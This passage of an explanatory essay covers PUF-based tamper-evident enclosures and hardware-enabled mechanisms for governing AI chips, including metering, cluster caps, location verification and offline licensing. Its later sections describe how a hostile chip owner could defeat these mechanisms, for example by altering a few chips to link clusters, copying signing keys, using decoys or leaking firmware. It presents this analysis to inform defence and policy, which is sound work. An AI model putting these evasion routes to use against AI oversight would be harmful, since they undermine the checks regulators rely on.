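The last row is the safest starting point for a key, but not all of its 443 bits are usable. The helper data for error correction would reveal some of them, as in the coating example. Neighbouring values are also slightly related. In a test with 32 intervals, someone who knew all the values around a missing one still faced 3.7 bits of uncertainty about it, or 3.1 bits if they also knew the values further out. The team left the choice of an error-correcting code to a later paper, so the cover had no final key length. A symmetric key needs only 128 or 256 bits, so an intact cover has plenty.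 It is harder to say how many bits remain unknown to an attacker who has damaged part of the cover and read the rest.

### The position paper for NATO

Immler drew more general conclusions in *Future-Proof Access Denial Systems*, a position paper for NATO. He presented it online on 9 November 2021, according to the programme of the NATO Science & Technology Organization's *AVT-337 Research Workshop on Anti-tamper protective systems for NATO operations* (2021), and was one of the workshop's three co-chairs. The organisers gave PUF-based protection as an example of a technology that existing security standards might not adequately cover.

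Immler argued that any PUF that isn't tamper-evident should be considered insecure against physical attack. This includes the most common kind, which uses random variations inside a chip and can't detect that someone has opened the device and connected a probe elsewhere. Immler and Uppund cite good evidence for this view, including five studies in which researchers attacked PUFs of this kind with equipment found in ordinary testing laboratories. The rule is strict, though, because a chip PUF can still be better than a key stored in memory, particularly against a thief who has only the switched-off device and little equipment.

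He also argued that protection should not depend on a secret layout. Cryptographers have long applied the same principle to ciphers, which should remain secure even if everyone knows how they work. Enclosure makers have often relied on secret layouts, and the mesh layout in IBM's module, for example, differs from device to device. The 2019 team had also expected a finished product to include some obfuscation. A hidden layout slows down a first attack, but it helps much less once the attacker has bought a few devices and taken them apart.

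His third demand was that designers state the difficulty of an attack in bits, as cryptographers do. The drilling tests on the 2019 cover are an example. A 0.3 mm hole should spoil at least 23 values, and at 3.46 bits each, the attacker would have to guess about 80 bits. Repairing the 5 mm hole left 18 values wrong, or 62 bits. Repairing the 0.3 mm hole left eight values wrong, or about 28 bits, which an ordinary computer can search quickly.

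These figures make the danger of repairs much clearer than a count of damaged values does, but they measure only how hard the guessing is. An attacker must first obtain all the undamaged values. Certification laboratories' scores are less precise but include the difficulty of that step, so a buyer would want to know both.

Immler named two weaknesses of the 2019 cover itself. An attacker may be able to repair the mesh after drilling, and it is hard to trust a device that has been switched off. No alarm is active while the power is off, so the attacker can work on the device for weeks, make mistakes and try again. The device checks itself only at the next start, using electronics that the attacker may also have had access to. Repairs are most dangerous in this situation because the attacker has plenty of time to make them.

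The 2019 team had considered laser drilling impractical, but Garb and colleagues later wrote that lasers can make holes just tens of micrometres wide. A thick casing and resin would still make it difficult to reach the circuit board through such a hole. Garb and colleagues concluded that error correction can't deal with holes this small and that designers need other countermeasures.

### Treating the attacker as an eavesdropper

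The main purpose of their paper was to find a code that distinguishes an intact cover from a drilled one. They adapted an idea that the information theorist Aaron Wyner published in 1975. If an eavesdropper receives a message over a worse channel than the intended recipient does, a suitable code can let the recipient read the message while the eavesdropper learns almost nothing. Here, the better channel is an intact cover affected by noise and temperature, and the worse channel is a cover with a drill hole.

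The device generates a random secret and encodes it as a string of 128 symbols, C. It combines C with the quantized cover values X and stores the result, W = C ⊕ X. At the next start, it removes the newly measured values from W to get C with some errors, then decodes this to recover the secret. Because the secret is random, the owner can enrol the device again with a new secret, for instance after transport.

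The code is a polar code, which makes some of the 128 positions very reliable and others very unreliable. In the best version, with eight intervals, 26 positions are too unreliable to use even with an intact cover, so the code fills them with a fixed value. Another 22 are so reliable that an attacker could read them from a drilled cover, so they contain only random filler. The remaining 80 positions carry the secret.

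Garb and colleagues reported 100 bits of security from 306 bits of entropy. The 306 bits come from all 102 usable positions at three bits each, including the 66 bits of filler that an attacker can read. The 100 bits are their estimate of what an attacker would still have to guess. Finer intervals reduced that number. With 32 intervals and no stored offsets, the secret had 275 bits, but the attacker had to guess only 57.

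These results come from simulations based on measured covers. At 20 °C, the eight-interval version failed one to four times in a million starts, depending on the decoder, and the 32-interval version failed about three to seven times. The attacker's channel represents a drilled cover with at least one broken electrode of each type. A good repair would make that channel more like the intact one, which would probably reduce the 100 bits.

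The code works between +5 and +35 °C, which is hardly better than the range of IBM's battery-backed modules. The 2019 team tested covers from −20 to +60 °C and found a drift of less than 1.7 femtofarads in a representative group of values. Garb and colleagues examined the same data and found that most changes were within about 9 femtofarads, but the largest was about 20, three times the width of an interval in the original design. A range of +5 to +35 °C may be enough for an HSM in a data centre. It would be a serious restriction outdoors, and *PUF-Based Tamper Protection for Global Satellite Navigation* (2025) is about systems that must protect their secrets in unprotected or even hostile surroundings.

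The eight-interval version also needs the stored offsets. Its intervals are equally probable, and Immler had rejected intervals of this type because their offsets leak information. Garb and colleagues accepted the leakage because the offsets are inside the enclosure and hard to reach. Maringer and Hiller (2025), in *Information Theoretic Analysis of PUF-Based Tamper Protection*, instead sought guarantees that hold even if an attacker has partial information about both the cover's values and the helper data. They also required that the quantization helper data reveal nothing about the key. For one practical scenario, they calculated that 128-bit security needs at least 459 PUF cells with three bits each.

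The minimum of 459 values depends on how much the attacker is assumed to know, and it comes from a scenario rather than a measurement of the 2019 cover. The cover has only 128 values, but this doesn't establish that it falls short by a factor of more than three. Garb and colleagues' estimate of 100 bits rests on different assumptions about the helper data, so the two results can't be compared directly.

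If a designer needed 459 values, the 2019 layout would have to grow from 16 electrodes of each type to about 31. Fitting them into the same area would leave fewer track crossings in each node. By the 2019 team's model, each value would then vary only about half as much and lose nearly one bit of entropy, unless the designer also reduced the noise or made the tracks finer.

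## From secure enclosures to AI chip governance

In August 2024, specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy met at a workshop to discuss how AI training chips could help outsiders check what developers use them for. The workshop led to a paper, *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), published the following May. Immler is the fifth of its ten authors. Gabriel Kulp, one of the three lead authors, may have been the link to Immler, since he was affiliated with Oregon State as well as the RAND Corporation, a policy research institute. In July 2025, O'Gara and colleagues presented the work at a workshop of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML).

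This paper is Immler's only known publication on AI governance. It has ten authors and does not specify who wrote which part, so its arguments belong to all of them. But it does cite B-TREPID, Immler's first battery-free enclosure, both as a mesh that detects intruders and as a source of keys.

They focus on hardware because it is much harder to copy than data or algorithms. The most capable models need huge numbers of AI accelerators, specialised chips that only a few companies can design or make. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function built into this equipment that reports or limits how the owner uses it.

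### Four mechanisms

Verifiable training and inference (inference means running a finished model) would let developers prove facts about a model without handing it over. For example, a meter on the chip counts clock cycles, and a security module signs the count with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the count came from that chip. More ambitious versions would recognise AI training from its pattern of activity, or confirm that a dataset contained no material on building weapons. None of these checks can be trusted if the chip's owner can tamper with the meter, which would put a genuine signature on a false count, or copy the key, which would let the owner sign any count.

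The counts also have to cover every chip in a training run, which verifiable cluster configuration is meant to ensure. Manufacturers could sell chips in fixed groups with only a slow connection to the outside, or a regulator could set an adjustable cap on how many chips may communicate. A cap could be enforced by encrypting the traffic between chips and controlling who gets the keys. When the paper appeared, Nvidia's H100 could encrypt its connection to the host computer but probably needed extra hardware to encrypt the faster links between accelerators. According to VentureBeat, Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72, announced in January 2026, encrypts the links among all 72 of its accelerators. This protects the owner's data, but enforcing a cap would also require someone other than the owner to control the keys.

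An attacker might need to compromise only a few chips to defeat a cap. During training, separate groups of chips can work on different data and periodically average their gradients, the corrections to the model. A few altered chips could secretly pass these averages between two supposedly separate clusters, which would then train a single model.

Location verification relies on timing. A server in a known place sends the chip a challenge, and the chip signs a reply. No signal travels faster than light, which covers 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Internet traffic is slower and takes detours, so a practical system would estimate distance from typical delays. Someone with a private fibre line could then make a chip seem closer than it is. Someone who copied the chip's signing key could deceive the system more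 completely, because a decoy in an approved country could answer for a chip in a prohibited one.

With offline licensing, a chip would stop or slow down after a set amount of computation until it received a new licence. Intel already sells licences that unlock functions of its processors. An AI chip would check the issuer's signature, the device number in the licence and a counter that prevents reuse. It would need only the issuer's public key, so it wouldn't have to store a secret that could be stolen. But an owner could bypass the licensing if they managed to replace that key and issue their own licences, or to disable the circuits that measure computation or slow the chip down.

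### The owner as attacker

A bank that buys a hardware security module (HSM) wants its protection to work, but with AI chip governance mechanisms, the chip's owner may have the strongest reason to break in. The owner can keep the chip in a private building, switch it off for weeks and practise on identical chips. In his NATO paper, Immler named repairs and the difficulty of trusting a switched-off device as weaknesses of his enclosure, and an owner is in the best position to exploit both. Trusted execution environments (TEEs), protected areas of a processor that keep code and data confidential during use, were not designed to withstand an owner with unsupervised physical access.

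How much protection is enough depends on what the owner has to lose. O'Gara and colleagues distinguish three settings, taken from *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2024). In a minimally adversarial setting, attackers spend little and strongly want to avoid discovery. Covert attackers will spend heavily but still want to stay hidden. Open attackers spend even more and don't care whether they are discovered. A cloud company that depends on its chip supplier might fall into the first group, and a government that has decided to abandon a treaty might fall into the last.

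Tamper-evident chips may be enough against covert attackers if inspectors can examine them. CNAS called such chips a promising and relatively feasible next step. Suppose an owner has altered 1,000 of 100,000 chips and the damage always shows. An inspector who examines 300 chips at random has about a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If the owner has altered only ten, the chance drops to 3%. Sampling would therefore work well against an owner who has to alter every chip whose use they want to hide, but poorly against one who needs only a few altered chips to connect two clusters.

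### Erasing a key or disabling a chip

James Petrie, another of the ten authors, had been working on a more detailed design. In *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, dated the same month as the workshop, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2024) proposed mechanisms that manufacturers could add to AI accelerators. Petrie and Aarne (2025) worked out the engineering in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*. In their design, a dedicated processor checks whether the accelerator follows the agreed rules, and a secure enclosure protects it.

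They distinguish between verifying what a developer has done and guaranteeing what it will do in future, and the usefulness of Immler's enclosure would depend largely on which is needed. Tamper evidence is enough for verification. For a guarantee, the enclosure has to disable the chip permanently before anyone can get around the rules.

An enclosure like B-TREPID suits the first task. The chip could encrypt its signing key with a key derived from the enclosure. If the owner drilled into the enclosure, even with the power off, the chip could no longer sign reports, and a regulator expecting those reports would notice.

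The second task is much harder. A thief who breaks into an HSM wants the keys, so erasing them defeats the attack. But an AI chip can still do calculations after its keys are erased. Erasing the enclosure's key would disable the chip only if that key protected something the chip can't run without, such as its firmware, the built-in software that controls it. Petrie and Aarne point out that a sophisticated attacker would need to obtain that firmware only once to unlock all their chips, and that a single dishonest employee of the manufacturer could leak it. Protecting calibration values that differ from chip to chip instead would avoid this problem, unless the attacker also obtained the procedure for measuring them.

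Petrie and Aarne also worried that deriving a key might take seconds, too slow to respond to some attacks. The 2019 cover takes 384 milliseconds at start-up and then runs faster checks continuously, so this seems a minor problem. Their concern about probing is more serious, because the chip has to read the same secret at every start and an attacker might intercept it on the internal wiring. Designers would have to place that wiring where nobody could reach it without destroying the enclosure.

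The alternative is to destroy the chip's ability to work, which O'Gara and colleagues acknowledge is harder than deleting information. The chip could blow fuses that store calibration values, or release a burst of high voltage from a capacitor. Petrie and Aarne consider the capacitor suitable for adding to existing designs. A more experimental option is a thin layer of nanothermite, a reactive material that burns hot enough to destroy the circuits. Designers could also put an essential function on reconfigurable logic and erase its configuration, though a leaked copy of the configuration would again undo the protection.

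The destructive methods need energy at the moment of the attack, but the owner can unplug the chip first. O'Gara and colleagues therefore suggest putting a battery inside the enclosure to keep it active during shipping and storage. They also mention layers of batteries, so that removing an outer one would trigger a response from a smaller one inside. Immler's enclosure was designed to eliminate the battery, which this proposal reintroduces so that the enclosure can disable the chip.

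No published enclosure offers much assurance against a determined government. Petrie and Aarne think state attackers can probably defeat the best current ones, but find it hard to estimate the cost per device. That cost matters because an attack that is affordable for one chip may be impractical for 100,000. O'Gara and colleagues propose several ways to raise it, including sensors that check one another and designs that vary from chip to chip, so that one successful method wouldn't work on all of them. They also want regular audits against standards modelled on FIPS 140, with added requirements for side-channel attacks and high-performance chips.

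The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) also calls for accelerators that protect models under physical attack, but it addresses a much easier problem because the owner is on the defender's side. Its purpose is to prevent the theft of a developer's models, so the developer has a strong incentive to guard the building, shield the racks and report an intrusion.

### Heat, maintenance and false alarms

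Cooling may be the hardest engineering problem. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which the enclosure has to let out without giving an attacker a way in. Petrie and Aarne consider a very thin, heat-conducting enclosure between the chip and its cooling plate. A larger enclosure could surround both the chip and the plate, with air passing through a metal foam that blocks any straight path to the chip. In a liquid-cooled system, a sealed coolant loop inside the enclosure could pass its heat to a second loop outside it.

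Heat could also affect the key. The best code that Garb and colleagues found for the 2019 cover works only between 5 and 35 °C, and an enclosure close to a 1,200-watt chip would probably get hotter than that. The cover's tests didn't include anything comparable to an AI accelerator. O'Gara and colleagues suggest testing some of the protections on FPGAs first if chip designers won't cooperate.

A larger enclosure, around a whole server or rack, is easier to cool and to adapt to different chips. But it gives an attacker access to many chips at once, and one of them will eventually need repair. If each chip had a 1% chance of failing in a year, a sealed rack of 72 would have about an even chance of at least one failure in that time. The owner could install spares in advance and leave broken chips in place. According to Petrie and Aarne, this is easier in Nvidia's racks, where the chips connect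 through a central hub, than in Google's grids, where one failed chip disrupts the routes between others.

False alarms that are rare on any one chip would be frequent across a data centre. If each chip raised one false alarm every ten years, 100,000 chips would raise about 27 a day. Training would be interrupted constantly if each alarm halted the chip until someone checked it, and the owner would lose a tenth of the fleet every year if each alarm destroyed the chip. An occasional failure to derive a key is much less harmful, because a restart would usually fix it. Immler and Uppund calculated about nine such failures per million starts for one version of their scheme, which would mean roughly one a day among 100,000 chips that each started once a day.

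As a rough guess, Petrie and Aarne put the acceptable increase in cost at 1–2% ordinarily, 5% if regulations required the protection, and 20% with strong political support. Time may be a bigger constraint than money. They estimate that adding a mechanism to all leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for frontier development for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. Even if manufacturers had started in December 2026, the process would end between 2030 and 2034. Both groups therefore see great value in protections that can be added to existing hardware. *New funding round on hardware-enabled mechanisms (HEMs)*, a call for research proposals, also favours retrofits and firmware updates.

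Chips without any mechanism remain a problem throughout this period. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) points out that signed reports can't reveal what happens in a data centre that a country hasn't declared. Chips that block prohibited uses could close this gap, but only if they were tamper-proof, and the paper describes major technical challenges and serious tradeoffs.

Guarding the building may be more practical in the near term. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* proposes guards, inspections and off-the-shelf equipment installed around existing chips. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) suggests special verification hardware in data centres and a facility that both sides have checked. It considers this possible within a few years if governments make a serious effort. An enclosure would then be one of several protections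 and wouldn't have to withstand an owner who can work on it undisturbed.

### Surveillance and concentrated power

The Clipper chip is the precedent most likely to worry critics. The US National Security Agency developed it in the 1990s with a back door that would let agencies listen to encrypted calls once they had established their authority. Concerns about privacy and technical weaknesses prevented its wide adoption.

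O'Gara and colleagues raise this comparison themselves. They concede that an agency with enough access to AI chips could spy on companies and restrict legitimate work, and that even a well-behaved agency would attract hackers. Leaks, or the fear of them, could also push developers to race ahead with less regard for safety.

They propose to monitor only the most powerful systems. They cite an estimate that high-end data-centre AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced as of 2023. Under their proposal, owners would know what information leaves their chips and agree to its release. Several countries would have to approve any change to the rules, and chips would reject updates without this approval. They also recommend judicial review, protection for whistleblowers and publication of the mechanism's design.

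They also propose that the chip enforce the rules itself, so that it has less to report to a regulator. This improves privacy but makes physical protection harder, because the chip must refuse forbidden work even after its owner has opened it. Reporting is easier to secure but reveals more. Strict enforcement with little surveillance would therefore require the kind of enclosure that engineers are least sure how to build.

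CNAS (2024) counters the privacy objection in a December report. It warns that without export controls, preventing malicious uses of AI could require an intrusive surveillance regime, and suggests that hardware mechanisms might be a better compromise. Whether they are depends on how governments use them. Most of the safeguards in the 2025 paper are legal or political, and an enclosure can't enforce those.

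### Rules and products in 2026

One of the policies that O'Gara and colleagues hoped to support was Executive Order 14110, which required developers to tell the US government about any AI system trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before their paper appeared.

Thresholds of this kind can also go out of date. They are based on the assumption that models trained with more computation are more capable, for which O'Gara and colleagues cite a 2020 study of scaling laws. But O'Gara and colleagues also expect training methods to keep changing, which could alter what regulators need to measure. If developers learned to train equally capable models with less computation, even a perfectly secure meter would not trigger a report. A lower threshold would catch more of these models but also cover more developers, which conflicts with the promise to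 monitor only a few.

Location verification has attracted more political support. Tavenner (2026), in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Reuters reported in May 2025 that Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, planned a bill to track chips and stop unlicensed ones from booting. These ideas closely resemble two of the paper's four mechanisms.

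Later that month, eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require manufacturers to include location verification in exported AI chips, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill was more cautious about enforcement. CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership* explains that the draft prohibited features that could disable a chip without due process and left throttling to a later study.

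In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), which cites MIT Technology Review, Foster says Nvidia staff told him privately that they could meet the requirements. He had nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not comment. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, points to working prototypes on H100 chips. The prototypes are good evidence that a chip can report its location, but weaker evidence that a hostile owner can't fake the report.

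Nvidia has its own tool, Fleet Intelligence, which it announced in December 2025. It lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and could indicate which country the chips are in. Nvidia wouldn't say whether the tool could prevent smuggling. On 30 November, Dille (2026) reported in *Nvidia announces expanded export control and national security programs* that the company was extending its efforts, the same week its chief executive was due to testify before Congress.

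Three days later, Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach three chip-export bills to the annual defence bill, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The Chip Security Act had been a candidate in November, but its inclusion was still uncertain on 4 December because the final text was not yet public.

The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism", which could be software, firmware, hardware, physical protection or periodic audits. Rehman (2026), a blogger without legal training, objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that owners could move incriminating equipment before an inspector arrived. The objection is sound, and it applies equally to tamper-evident chips, since random sampling fails if the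 owner can remove the altered ones first. Audits alone could satisfy the March version, so manufacturers would have no legal reason to put AI chips in tamper-resistant enclosures unless the department specifically demanded them.
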